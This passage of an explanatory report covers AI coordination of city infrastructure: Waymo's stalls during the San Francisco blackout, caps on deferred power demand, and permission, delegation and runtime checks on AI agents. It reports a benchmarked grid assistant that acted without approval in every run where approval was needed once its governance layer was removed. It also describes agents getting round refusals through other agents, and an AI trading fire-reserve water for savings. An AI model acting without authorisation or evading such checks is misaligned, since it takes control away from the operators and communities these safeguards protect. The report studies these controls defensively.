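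| Sunday | Waymo resumes service, except where the power is still out | Waymo |
| Tuesday, 4:31 a.m. | PG&E restores power to the last customers | PG&E |

The failure cascaded from the substation to the traffic signals and then to the cars. It also escalated, because the stopped cars slowed emergency services, including a crew at the fire that had caused the power cut.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote employee to confirm that it may proceed and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many requests came at once that a backlog formed. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment and had not yet adapted them to its larger fleet.

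Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the CPUC's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. Some accounts, including SFCTA's summary of a city hearing, reported this as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but one car could make several stops. The count also includes stops in ordinary congestion, so it overstates the number caused by dark signals.

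In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026) that its roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders moved two more. The city's records contain at least four incidents in which first responders moved a car.

SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was 41 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city probably missed many incidents, because staff were busy running services and its records were not designed to measure the effects of driverless cars.

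Neither side has published how long the cars blocked traffic in total, and Waymo's representatives declined to say at the March hearing, according to SFCTA. The share of stops that ended without human retrieval is a poor measure of harm because it counts a car that waits 20 minutes in front of an ambulance and then drives away as a success.

#### How the company and regulators responded

Waymo apologised at the hearing and said that a sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, and that staff can mark a whole region as blacked out. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that Waymo can now send instructions to its entire fleet, so that cars in a regional outage do not need to ask for help at each dark signal.

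In early January, the CPUC asked for the number of stops. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes the conference at which Waymo withheld the number. Three weeks later the company disclosed it voluntarily, but maintained that it could keep such data confidential in future. The city also wants the location and duration of every stop, because emergency planners could then see which routes are most at risk.

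California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, soon began talking to Waymo and other companies about emergencies (Insurance Journal, 2025). In April it adopted new rules, partly to implement a 2024 law. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the main requirements. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. Companies must also report immobilised cars, and the DMV can limit fleet sizes if public safety requires it.

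In August, the CPUC's staff approved Waymo's expansion to more of California after asking how the company would protect riders during major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the San Francisco power cut. The staff ruled the objection outside the scope of their review in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), noting that the DMV was responsible for safe operation on public roads. One service's effects on another can easily involve more than one regulator, so somebody has to assign responsibility for them in advance.

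### Why a stop that is safe for one car can be harmful when many do it

A single car that stops at a confusing junction and waits for advice causes a short delay and may prevent a crash. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the failure in San Francisco was in operational management rather than in the cars. This fits the backlog Waymo described, because stopping to wait for advice worked only while few cars needed help at once.

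This can change quickly. Suppose a hypothetical fleet has 100 cars and ten remote helpers, each of whom can answer one request a minute. Normally, each car asks for help after every 20 minutes of driving, so the fleet sends about five requests a minute. The helpers answer promptly, and about five cars are waiting at any moment.

In a power cut, the cars meet so many dark signals that they ask after every five minutes of driving. The helpers are now always busy, and the average wait is:

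*W = N ÷ μ − D*

Here *N* is the number of cars, *μ* is the number of requests the helpers can answer each minute, and *D* is the number of minutes a car drives between requests. The wait is 100 ÷ 10 − 5, or five minutes. Each car now spends as long waiting as driving, so about 50 of the 100 cars are stopped in traffic at any moment. That is ten times as many as before, although the cars need help only four times as often.

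If the fleet doubles to 200 cars and the number of helpers stays the same, the wait rises to 15 minutes and about 150 cars are stopped. This supports SFMTA's proposal that emergency planning requirements grow with a company's fleet and service area. In March, Waymo told KQED that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide and could add more when demand rose. It did not tell the hearing how many extra staff it had hired for surges.

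The calculation leaves out how stopped cars affect each other. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis. Remote helpers who answer requests in the order they arrive may spend time on a car that cannot move until the one in front does. Smith suggests that clearing such a jam requires treating the cars as parts of one system and choosing which to free first. He also raises the possibility of a wider communications failure that would cut cars off from remote help.

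A limit for each car, such as "stop and ask if unsure", therefore needs a matching limit for the fleet, which could cap how many cars may wait for help in one district. At the cap, the company would stop sending cars into the district and use its helpers to clear those already there. Waymo's alert for surges in requests provides part of this, but someone must still decide when to suspend service. On 20 December, Waymo suspended service almost an hour after requests had risen well above normal.

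Fixing the response to dark signals did not solve the wider problem. On 4 July 2026, cars stalled again in the crowds around San Francisco's fireworks. The New York Times' *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that several ran out of battery power and that traffic kept tow trucks from reaching them. In KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), the president of the local firefighters' union said that when the first car in a line does not know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights." The mayor asked the state for standards that cover extraordinary conditions as well as typical ones.

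In November, Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reported more traffic jams after cars could not get through flooded streets. Waymo paused service after the cars got stuck. Five days later, with another storm forecast, it paused Bay Area rides in advance (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). An early pause keeps the cars out of the way, but people who rely on them must find other transport just as the weather turns bad.

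### How deferred demand can break a limit twice

Coordination can fail without any broken equipment. Consider an invented district whose electricity arrives through one feeder, a power line that can carry 100 MW. On a hot afternoon, demand will be 106 MW for two hours and then 96 MW for the rest of the evening. To avoid load shedding, in which the grid operator cuts some customers off, three services agree to postpone some of their use:

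- Water pumps defer 2 MW, or 4 MWh over the two hours.
- Cold stores defer 1 MW, or 2 MWh.
- Bus chargers defer 3 MW, or 6 MWh.

This brings demand down to exactly 100 MW. But the services have only postponed using their 12 MWh. The tanks still need filling, the cold stores have warmed slightly, and the buses still need to run in the morning. Suppose each service has its own AI, with a rule to catch up within two hours. Together they add 6 MW to the 96 MW of other demand. The feeder then carries 102 MW and exceeds its limit again, although each AI has followed its rules.

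A joint cap on recovery solves the problem. The feeder has 100 − 96 = 4 MW to spare, so the three services together may add no more than 4 MW. Recovery then takes 12 MWh ÷ 4 MW = 3 hours.

| Hour | Demand without deferral | Each service recovers in two hours | Joint cap of 4 MW on recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| 2 | 106 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| 3 | 96 MW | 102 MW | 100 MW |
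| 4 | 96 MW | 102 MW | 100 MW |
| 5 | 96 MW | 96 MW | 100 MW |
| 6 | 96 MW | 96 MW | 96 MW |

Each of the three columns adds up to 596 MWh, so the cap affects when people use electricity, not how much they use. Faster recovery would be worse, because if every service caught up within one hour, demand would reach 96 + 12 = 108 MW, which is higher than the original peak.

A real plan would need some margin, since a small forecasting error would push demand above 100 MW. Keeping 1 MW in reserve during recovery would reduce the cap to 3 MW and lengthen recovery to four hours. Cold stores may also use extra energy to cool down again. If that raised the energy to be recovered from 12 to 13.2 MWh, recovery under a 4 MW cap would take 3.3 hours.

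Because recovery takes longer, water tanks stay low for another hour, leaving less water in reserve if demand jumps. A bus may also not be charged in time for its departure. The grid operator therefore cannot set the joint cap from the feeder's capacity alone. The cap also has to be compatible with each service's own limits.

### What joint control of energy and water would have to balance

A service may be able to defer only a little electrical load. The pumps for the water tank described earlier in this report deliver 200 gallons a minute. They use about 8 kW if they lift the water 150 feet and are 70% efficient. Deferring the 2 MW in the feeder example would take about 250 pumping stations of this size, though a city would also have larger pumps.

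The tank is full at 25 feet, and the pumps must start by the time the water falls to 23.5 feet. At 10,000 gallons per foot, that leaves 15,000 gallons to use while the pumps are off. This supply lasts 50 minutes at the peak demand of 300 gallons a minute and 75 minutes at 200 gallons a minute, so the pumps can't stay off for a two-hour power shortage at either rate.

An AI coordinator that planned only for the grid might keep the pumps off anyway. After two hours at peak demand, the tank would have lost 36,000 gallons, and its water level would have fallen to 21.4 feet, which is 0.6 feet into the fire reserve. Keeping the pumps off would have shifted about 16 kWh of the station's electricity use to later in the day.

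A coordinator that planned for both services would treat the pumps' 50 minutes as a fixed limit and look elsewhere for the remaining reduction. It would need to know the tank's depth, the forecast water demand and the pump-start threshold, but it would not need permission to change that threshold. If the grid emergency were severe enough to justify using the fire reserve, people with authority over both the water and the fire risk would make that decision.

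### One coordinator, separate AIs or a market

A central coordinator could control recovery for all three services in the feeder example. If the buses had to leave early, it could give their chargers most of the 4 MW first, then shift power to the cold stores and pumps. It could also revise the schedule when demand changed. However, the services would have to share live data and accept outside commands, and one faulty forecast could cause poor decisions in all three. Learning to control many parts together can also be difficult, as Mullapudi and colleagues found with connected stormwater basins, even though those belonged to a single service.

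Alternatively, each service could keep its own AI and accept a fixed share of the joint cap. Shares of about 1.3 MW for the pumps, 0.7 MW for the cold stores and 2 MW for the chargers would let all three recover in three hours. A runtime check at each service could enforce that service's share without seeing the others' data. But if the cold stores recovered early, their 0.7 MW would go unused unless the services could pass it on. And if other demand rose from 96 to 98 MW, the feeder would carry 102 MW even though every service kept to its share. Someone would need to update the shares as conditions changed, or set them low enough to leave a margin.

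A market could divide the capacity by price. A low price for everyone after the peak might repeat the original mistake by giving all three AIs a reason to recover at once. The grid operator could avoid this by auctioning 4 MW of recovery capacity for each hour. But the highest bidder would recover first, and a bus company might outbid a water utility whose tank was close to its fire reserve. People would therefore have to set aside capacity for essential needs before the auction.

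Services could also negotiate directly, with the cold stores passing unused capacity to the buses, for example. Pittsburgh's Surtrac traffic signals coordinate without a central controller by exchanging traffic forecasts. They are a limited precedent, because the junctions all serve the same purpose and nobody has to weigh cold storage against bus delays.

Separate AIs with an enforced joint cap look easiest to inspect when the services belong to different organisations. An outsider could check compliance from the feeder's meter and one meter at each service, without understanding how the AIs work. A central coordinator might use the spare capacity better, particularly when conditions change quickly. It could operate under the same cap, so a city could protect the feeder without trusting the coordinator's plan.

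California's new rules for driverless cars contain an agreed limit of this kind. Emergency officials define an area, and the company has to keep its fleet out of it. The officials do not steer the cars or see their software.

Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal (2026), in *Governing What the EU AI Act Excludes*, propose a more elaborate arrangement for cities with many AI systems. They place an orchestration layer between the individual AIs and the city's own governance, with 25 governance measures across the three layers. In their example, one system changes the traffic signals on a street while another curtails power. Each system may meet its own obligations, yet residents suffer the combined effect and have no single authority to hold accountable. They also traced how their measures would respond to a chain of failures among three systems documented in the United Arab Emirates. This tests whether the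 design covers the case on paper, but cannot show that the systems would react in time.

Controlled tests of several AIs working across services would have to measure how each trade-off affects both services. The multi-AI benchmark by Marchesini and colleagues, for instance, covers only electricity. A similar test for energy and water would need to count broken limits in both services and measure how long each took to recover, because an AI could otherwise score well on the electricity feeder while emptying the water tanks.

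### AI depends on the services it helps to manage

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that AI and critical infrastructure increasingly depend on each other. AI helps to manage electricity, transport and communications, but it runs in data centres that need power, water and telecoms links. An AI coordinator could therefore fail during the shortage it was supposed to manage. If it decided which districts should lose power, it could cut off a mobile mast or data centre it relied on.

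San Francisco had a small version of this problem. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut that darkened the traffic signals also hit Waymo's facilities and knocked out mobile networks. Waymo attributes the jams to a backlog of requests rather than to lost communications. A longer or wider outage could combine a backlog with lost communications.

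Pendleton and colleagues compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems that they still struggle to contain. They expect dependence on AI to deepen as it gradually replaces workers, which would leave fewer people able to step in or reverse course. Their central recommendation is that governments and companies apply established methods for making technology resilient while they are still building AI into infrastructure, because later changes may be difficult and prohibitively expensive. They see current investment as a chance to pay for those measures.

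This argument is strongest for systems that would be hard to remove, such as a coordinator that runs pumps, batteries and chargers every minute. A utility that relies on one may not have enough staff who remember how to do the work. By contrast, a tool that recommends signal timings to engineers can fail for a week with little harm. A utility that spends early could waste money protecting an AI that it later abandons, so it would make sense to start with the systems whose loss would interrupt a service within hours.

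Kolasky's *From Code to Concrete* is more specific about the systems AI relies on, and calls for mapping, hardening and stress-testing them. In the feeder example, mapping would mean listing where the coordinator runs, which substation supplies that site and which network carries its commands. Hardening could mean adding a second communications route or moving essential functions to computers at the pumping stations and depots.

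A stress test could cut the coordinator's connection at the end of the second hour, the worst moment, because the three services then have 12 MWh to recover. If their local controllers respond by switching everything back on, demand could jump to 102 MW or more. Each site's fallback mode would therefore need to keep that site within its share of the 4 MW cap without any message from the coordinator.

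## Permissions for reading data, proposing actions and acting

A cap on how much power three services may draw after a shortage works only if something outside each AI can block a command that would exceed the cap. Permissions define in advance which data an AI coordinator can read and which actions it can propose or carry out.

Permissions usually follow the principle of least privilege: a program gets only the access its task requires. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, traces this to a classic list of principles by Saltzer and Schroeder, who were thinking of users, processes and files. The principle suits AI coordinators because nobody can foresee everything an AI might try. For example, an AI that only forecasts water demand should have no command that closes valves.

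### The checks on a single request

Suppose the AI at the pumping station described earlier forecasts a hot afternoon and proposes raising the pumps' start level from 23.5 to 24.5 feet to keep the tank fuller. A permission system would run several checks before any command reached the pumps.

Setting permissions would begin with identifying each agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), guidance from Australia's cyber security agency and five partner agencies, recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic keys and keeping a register of agents and their roles. The system refuses any agent missing from the register. If several agents share a key, someone who steals it can act as any of them, and the logs will look normal. Identity can also cover an agent's version. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes storing a digital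 fingerprint of the agent's definition, including its instructions and tools. If the fingerprint has changed when a task starts, someone has to register the agent again.

The AI also needs data, and CISA prefers designs that push data out of the control network over those that give the AI a standing connection into it. The utility could copy the tank's depth, flow and pump status to a separate database every minute, and the AI could work from the copy without a login to the controllers. A reading that is a minute old is good enough for an afternoon forecast, but software that decides whether to release a command should use the live reading.

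Next, the request has to name a tool (a function the AI can call) from a list of allowed tools. A list of allowed tools is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it excludes tools nobody thought to forbid. It still needs updating, since an outdated list can leave an agent with commands it should no longer have.

An allowed tool can still do damage if the AI gives it the wrong values, so software also checks each value. Here it would confirm that the AI manages this tank and that the new level is between 23.5 and 24.5 feet. This would catch a missing decimal point that turned 24.5 into 245, but not a level that is within range and wrong for the day.

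A step budget caps the number of tool calls the AI can make for one request. It stops an AI that keeps retrying a failed command, but it can cut off a long task that would have succeeded.

Some actions then need an operator's approval before the system can carry them out, though this does not ensure that the operator reads the request carefully. Each approval should cover one exact action, so that approval to close one valve cannot be used to close another. ASD's ACSC recommends that designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval.

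Approvals also have to expire, because conditions change. When the pumps are off and demand is at its peak of 300 gallons a minute, the tank's water level falls 0.15 feet in five minutes and 1.8 feet in an hour. The hourly drop is more than the 1.5-foot band in which the pumps normally switch on and off, so an operator who approved a pump delay an hour ago did so at a very different depth.

The underlying permission also needs an expiry date. ASD's ACSC recommends that credentials expire when the job is complete and that the system recheck the agent's authority at every request. If the system checks only at start-up, an agent can keep using a permission that someone has since withdrawn.

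### Why reading, simulating and acting need separate permissions

An AI system that can read a utility's data can leak it. If it can also run simulations, it can mislead operators, for example by testing a plan with the wrong pump capacity. Only a system that can act on the equipment can drain a tank. A utility that uses a single login for all three kinds of access takes on this last risk, the most serious, even if it only wants a forecast.

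ASD's ACSC suggests dividing the work between agents with separate roles, such as a reader, an actuator and an orchestrator. In *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) call for agents that help with grid research to have different permissions for retrieving documents, running code and changing assumptions. An agent that can freely change a simulation's assumptions could make an unworkable plan pass. They also say agents should not set safety boundaries or make grid-operating decisions on their own.

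The table shows what permissions for the invented water utility could look like. Its numbers are examples, not recommended values.

| Request | What the AI may do | Automatic check | Approval | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See tank depth, flow and pump status | Read a copy | Listed sensors only | None | One year |
| See network diagrams or customers' bills | Nothing | No access to these files | Not available | Not applicable |
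| Test a pumping plan on the digital twin | Simulate | At most 20 runs per request | None | One year |
| Change the twin's assumptions, such as pump capacity | Propose | Correct units, plausible range | Engineer | One use, within a day |
| Move the pump start level | Act under supervision | 23.5 to 24.5 feet, at most six pump starts an hour | None | 90 days |
| Close a main valve | Act after approval | Valve is on the list, twin predicts enough pressure | Duty operator | One use, within five minutes |
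| Change the 22-foot threshold or its own permissions | Nothing | No such tool exists | Not available | Not applicable |

The most debatable entry lets the AI move the pump start level without approval. ASD's ACSC would limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks for now. Its guidance mainly concerns agents built on language models, but CISA is wary of giving other kinds of AI direct control too. A cautious utility would therefore require approval for this action as well, at least at first.

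### The Greek transmission-grid assistant

Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, tested most of these checks together. They built a language-model assistant for the control room of a transmission grid operator. It answers questions with the help of a digital twin of the Greek grid, which has 35 connection points and 46 lines and draws on historical measurements. The language model chooses tools and arguments. A governance layer, which is ordinary software between the model and the twin, enforces four rules:

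- The assistant can run only the nine tools on an approved list.
- It can take at most five steps per request.
- It cannot run a tool with side effects until an operator approves.
- Every number in its reported results must come from the twin's services or from the checked details of the request.

The layer enforces the approval rule by issuing a single-use token that is valid for only one user, session, tool and set of arguments, and expires after 300 seconds. It enforces the rule on numbers by requiring the model to refer to each result by a label, such as F1. The layer then fills in the value, unit and time. If the model writes a number itself, the layer withholds the answer and shows a standard summary of the results.

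The benchmark has 118 tasks. Many are ordinary questions about demand, line loading or the layout of the grid. Others involve actions that need approval, malformed requests, missing data, failed services or hostile inputs. Test software checked each run against the audit log instead of relying on the assistant's own account.

Four language models each attempted every task three times, for a total of 1,416 runs. Their success rates ranged from 89.8% to 94.1%, but none of the runs broke a rule, because the layer does not rely on the model to obey the rules.

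Mylonas and colleagues also switched off one check at a time, using one of the models, and tested it on the tasks most relevant to that check:

| Check switched off | What happened |
|---|---|
| Argument check | 18 of 36 malformed requests went through |
| Allowed-tool list | All 9 requests for unlisted tools got through, then failed because no such tools existed |
| Approval gate | All 45 requests for actions that needed approval went ahead without it |
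| Step budget | 33 of 78 runs exceeded five steps, and the longest made 14 tool calls |

With the whole layer removed, the same model acted without authorisation in all 45 runs that required approval. Nothing else in the system could hold an action back, so this shows only that the model did not stop to ask on its own, not that it would override a refusal. In this setup, only 39.2% of the model's answers contained numbers that the twin's results fully supported.

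The layer added 12 milliseconds to each request with one user and 16 milliseconds with eight simultaneous users. The language model took about 1.9 seconds, so operators would hardly notice the delay from the checks.

The study also compared the assistant with a simple rule-based program behind the same layer. The program broke no rules either. It succeeded in 82.2% of its runs, compared with 94.1% for the assistant, and failed every task that needed several steps. A utility whose operators ask the same few questions every day might not need a language model.

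The layer did not prevent ordinary mistakes. In a longer test of 590 runs with one model, the assistant sometimes retrieved the wrong forecast or the wrong hour. In three runs it proposed simulating the loss of one power line when the task specified two. The layer held these proposals for approval, but test software acted as the operator and approved proposals automatically. The study therefore does not show whether a person would have noticed that the second line was missing.

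#### What the 99.8% lower bound means

A clean record over 1,416 runs does not prove that the failure rate is zero. Mylonas and colleagues therefore calculated the lowest rate of compliance that is reasonably consistent with *n* clean runs:

*lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)*

For 1,416 runs, this gives 99.79%. If the true rate were lower, the chance of a clean record would have been less than 5%.

A compliance rate of 99.79% still allows one failure in about 470 runs, or roughly two a day for an assistant that handles 1,000 requests daily. The layer's design is a better reason for confidence. The layer treats the model's output as data and never runs it as code, so the model cannot bypass the checks unless the layer has a flaw. Mylonas and colleagues assumed that the layer was trustworthy and have not formally verified it.

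The formula also assumes independent runs, but the researchers repeated the same 118 tasks, some of which shared wording. Counting each task only once would lower the bound to about 97.5%. The researchers caution that the bound describes their benchmark rather than live operation. Only 180 of the 1,416 runs tested the approval process directly, and the bound for those is 98.35%.

The benchmark tested decision support, not control of equipment. The three tools that needed approval were a simulation of line failures and two tools that start forecasts, so no run could have opened a breaker. The study is good evidence that software can confine a language model to approved tools, but showing that a tool is safe to use on real equipment requires tests of its physical consequences.

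### When every step is permitted but the sequence is not

Suppose the water utility lets its AI delay the pumps by up to ten minutes at a time. At peak demand, a full tank takes 50 minutes to fall to the level where the pumps must start. If the utility checks each delay separately, it would allow six in a row, even though they add up to an hour.

An AI can also expose sensitive information by combining actions it is permitted to take separately. For example, an AI with permission to read maintenance records and email contractors could read which stations lack a working backup pump and then reveal this weakness in an emailed report. An operator who approves the email can prevent this only if they know what the AI has read.

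Kaptein and colleagues explain that ordinary access control usually considers only who is asking and what type of action they want. They propose rules that also take account of earlier steps. Each rule is a function:

*π(A, P, s, Σ) = a number from 0 to 1*

Here *A* is the agent, *P* is the list of steps it has taken, *s* is the action it proposes next and *Σ* is a set of records that all the agents share. The result is the probability that the action would break the rule.

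The rule for pump delays needs only a running total. If *d* is the number of minutes of delay since the tank was last full, and *x* is the length of the proposed delay, then at peak demand:

*π = 0 if d + x ≤ 50, and π = 1 otherwise*

The sixth delay would bring the total to 60 minutes, so the system would refuse it. Keeping a few totals like this one is much quicker than rereading the agent's whole history at every step.

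The shared records matter when different agents take the steps. At a station with two pumps, for example, a maintenance agent might take one out of service for repair, and an energy agent might then switch off the other to save electricity. Neither agent's history would show a problem, but the station would have no pump running. A rule that counts the available pumps across both histories would block the second action.

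Some rules give a score between 0 and 1. For example, Kaptein and colleagues would score an outgoing message by the most sensitive data the agent has read, so level 3 on a 4-level scale gives 0.75. They combine the scores from several rules like this:

*v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…*

Scores of 0.75 and 0.2 give 1 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.8. The organisation decides how high a score has to be before the system blocks the action or asks a person.

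The 0.8 is not a true probability, because the formula treats the rules as independent and the 0.75 comes from a label rather than from any record of past leaks. Kaptein and colleagues list calibration as an open problem in their paper, which is conceptual and reports no experiments. They expect most rules in practice to be simple yes-or-no thresholds, which would also be easier for a utility's staff and regulators to inspect.

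Tallam lists six ways the system can respond besides allowing or refusing an action: pausing, escalating to a person, narrowing the agent's permissions, modifying the action, deferring it and rolling it back. After 45 minutes of pump delays, for instance, the system could shorten a ten-minute request to five minutes. Rolling back is less useful for physical services, because it can restore a setpoint but not the water that has already left the tank.

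A permission can also carry a duty. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that may install software on condition that it notifies the head of security by a deadline. If the agent misses the deadline, the system alerts someone. In early measurements, the paper's prototype checked permissions and duties in under 10 milliseconds. A water utility could similarly require an agent that is permitted to close a main valve to notify the fire service.

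Joshi and colleagues designed the prototype to refuse any action that no rule permits, and to refuse every action if the checker fails. This default is safe for sending emails or installing software but could be dangerous for pumps, so the local controller must still be able to start them when the tank is low and the checker is down.

### Delegation from one agent to another

Agents can pass work to each other. An operator might ask a planning agent for a pumping schedule, and the planner might send the commands to a second agent that carries them out. Suppose the second agent also has permission to close valves, because the maintenance crew uses it. If the system checks only the second agent's permissions, the planner can get a valve closed by sending that agent a command, even though the planner itself has no permission to close valves. Security researchers call this the confused deputy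 problem.

Tallam would solve it by considering everyone in the chain. If *C₁* to *Cₙ* are the sets of unexpired permissions held by each person or agent in the chain, the authority that remains at the end is their intersection:

*E = C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ*

In the water example, the sets might be:

- Operator: read the depth, change the pump start level, close a valve.
- Planner: read the depth, change the pump start level.
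- Second agent: change the pump start level, close a valve.

Changing the pump start level is the only action in all three sets, so the system will not close the valve. If the planner's permission expires at 6 p.m., the second agent cannot change the level on the planner's behalf after that, even if its own permission lasts longer.

ASD's ACSC adds that agents should not be able to change their own privileges. It would also require every delegation from one agent to another to have an expiry time and a record of the chain of grants. Joshi and colleagues apply the same checks to messages between agents as to tool calls, which makes it harder for an agent to get round a refusal by asking another agent for help.

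These limits also help when someone tries to mislead an agent through the text or data it reads. Such inputs can be hard to recognise, so Tallam focuses on what a misled agent can do. Even then, the agent cannot use authority that its chain of delegation lacks. In tests of Tallam's policy software, this limit held in every trial and decisions took a few microseconds. The trials did not include a benchmark with live agents.

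An agent can still do harm within its authority. If the planner passes on a bad forecast, the second agent may change the pump start level in response, and only the range check will limit the damage.

### How permissions widen without a decision

Joshi and colleagues describe a pattern from financial services. A firm introduces an agent to support decisions, then gradually relaxes the need for confirmation and raises the limits on what the agent may do alone. Eventually the agent has the authority of a high-risk system without anyone having decided to grant it, and the firm still governs it as a cautious pilot.

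This could easily happen at the water utility. For three months, operators approve every change the AI proposes to the pump start level, so a manager drops the approval step. During a heatwave, an engineer widens the permitted range and forgets to change it back. A contractor then connects the AI to two more stations. Each change seems reasonable, yet nobody has considered whether the AI should run three stations with so little supervision. Google, by contrast, made a deliberate decision when it dropped approvals for data-centre cooling.

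Expiry dates are probably the simplest defence, because a permission then ends unless someone decides to renew it. But renewal can become a formality. Reviewers should compare the current permissions with those the utility first approved, since comparing them with last month's version could miss a long series of small changes. ASD's ACSC also recommends logging every privilege change and regularly comparing the register with the agents that are actually running. The fingerprint proposed by Kaptein and colleagues would reveal new tools or instructions in an agent's definition, but not a wider range set in the permission system.

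Wider permissions should also depend on evidence. ASD's ACSC recommends increasing an agent's autonomy in phases and reducing it after failures. Meng and colleagues set out five stages for research agents, from explaining concepts and drafting code to coordinating research tasks. Each stage has its own controls. For example, an agent connected to simulation tools must run its code in an isolated environment and have its results checked against physical requirements.

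The water utility could set a similar test before it lets the AI system change the pump start level without approval. It might require 90 days in which operators recorded why they rejected any proposal and no approved change brought the tank close to its fire reserve. The new permission could then expire on a working day, and the pumps would return to their standard levels. If staff forgot to renew it, the utility would lose some efficiency but would not put the water supply at risk.

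## Physical limits and how software enforces them

An AI coordinator's permission to move the pump start level between 23.5 and 24.5 feet does not depend on how much water the town is using that day. To protect the fire reserve, software must also predict how each action would affect the tank and compare the result with a physical limit. Together, such limits form an operating envelope, the set of physical states that people have declared acceptable, written as measurable bounds.

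### From a decision to a rule for release

The decision "never drain the fire reserve" becomes a bound when the utility's engineer converts it into a depth, which is 22 feet for the tank at the pumping station. Suppose the tank is at 24 feet at the start of a 150-minute peak, when homes use 300 gallons a minute, and the AI proposes leaving the pumps off for the first *x* minutes. The level falls by 0.03 feet a minute while the pumps are off. Once they are delivering 200 gallons a minute, it falls by 0.01 feet a minute. The check can therefore predict the lowest depth:

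*lowest depth = 24 − 0.03x − 0.01(150 − x) = 22.5 − 0.02x*

A 15-minute delay gives 22.2 feet, which is above the bound, but the prediction could be wrong. The depth sensor might read 0.1 feet too high. If demand turned out 5% above the forecast, homes would use an extra 15 gallons a minute for 150 minutes, which is 2,250 gallons or 0.225 feet. Adding the two errors gives a safety margin of 0.325 feet, and the rule for release becomes:

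*release the action only if lowest depth − 0.325 ≥ 22*

This rule blocks the 15-minute delay, which could lower the tank level to 21.875 feet, but allows an eight-minute delay. The pump start level of 23.5 feet would not have stopped the longer delay, because the tank would still have been at 23.55 feet when the pumps came on.

Past records can show how often demand exceeds the forecast by more than 5%. Someone has to decide how often is acceptable, so the margin, like the 22-foot figure, needs a named owner.

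### Hard limits, soft targets and rate limits

A hard limit, such as the depth of the fire reserve, must hold whatever the consequences. A soft target, such as a low electricity bill, is something the AI should aim for but may miss. A rate limit restricts how fast or how often something changes. Examples include the cap of six pump starts an hour and the rule that stops a hotel's cooling valves from moving more than 10 percentage points in five minutes.

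Software outside the AI has to enforce hard limits. A penalty in the AI's reward can help it learn, but is not enough on its own. If the AI expects to save $40 on electricity by dipping into the fire reserve and the penalty is worth $30, it will dip into the reserve. Designers can also make the opposite mistake of turning every preference into a hard limit, which can leave the AI with no permitted action on a difficult day.

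Limits can also conflict. Suppose the pumps have started six times this hour when the tank falls to 22 feet. They should start a seventh time, because protecting the town with the depth limit matters more than protecting the motors with the rate limit. Software can make that choice only if people have ranked the limits beforehand.

### Constrained optimisation

One way to enforce limits is to build them into the calculation that chooses the action. If *x* is the current state of the system and *u* is an action, the software solves this problem:

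*minimise J(x, u) subject to gᵢ(x, u) ≤ bᵢ for every limit i*

Here *J* is the cost, each *gᵢ* is a quantity that people want to limit, such as the load on a cable, and *bᵢ* is its bound. The software discards any action that breaks a bound, however low its cost.

Rooftop solar in Australia shows how this can work for thousands of small systems. When many homes export power at once, voltages rise and equipment can overheat. *Prosumer-Driven Optimisation of Dynamic Operating Envelopes* (Nimalsiri, Mahdavi and Ratnam, 2026) explains that networks have traditionally given each customer a fixed export limit, such as 5 kW per phase. A fixed limit has to be safe in a wide range of conditions, so it often blocks exports that the network could carry. A dynamic operating envelope instead gives each customer import and export limits that change with network conditions.

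These envelopes are already reaching customers. Powercor's *Flexible exports is coming* (2026) announced that, from 1 July 2026, customers whose approved export limit was zero could choose a flexible connection. With one, they can usually export up to their inverter's capacity or 10 kW, whichever is lower, but Powercor may reduce the limit when the network is under strain.

Nimalsiri and colleagues would let customers request the limits they want. An optimisation program would then set limits as close as possible to those requests without breaking voltage or equipment limits. Suppose two homes want to export 8 kW and 6 kW through a transformer with room for 10 kW. If the program minimises the sum of the squared shortfalls, it cuts each request by 2 kW, so the homes may export 6 kW and 4 kW. Another formula would divide the capacity differently, so the choice of formula is partly a question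 of fairness.

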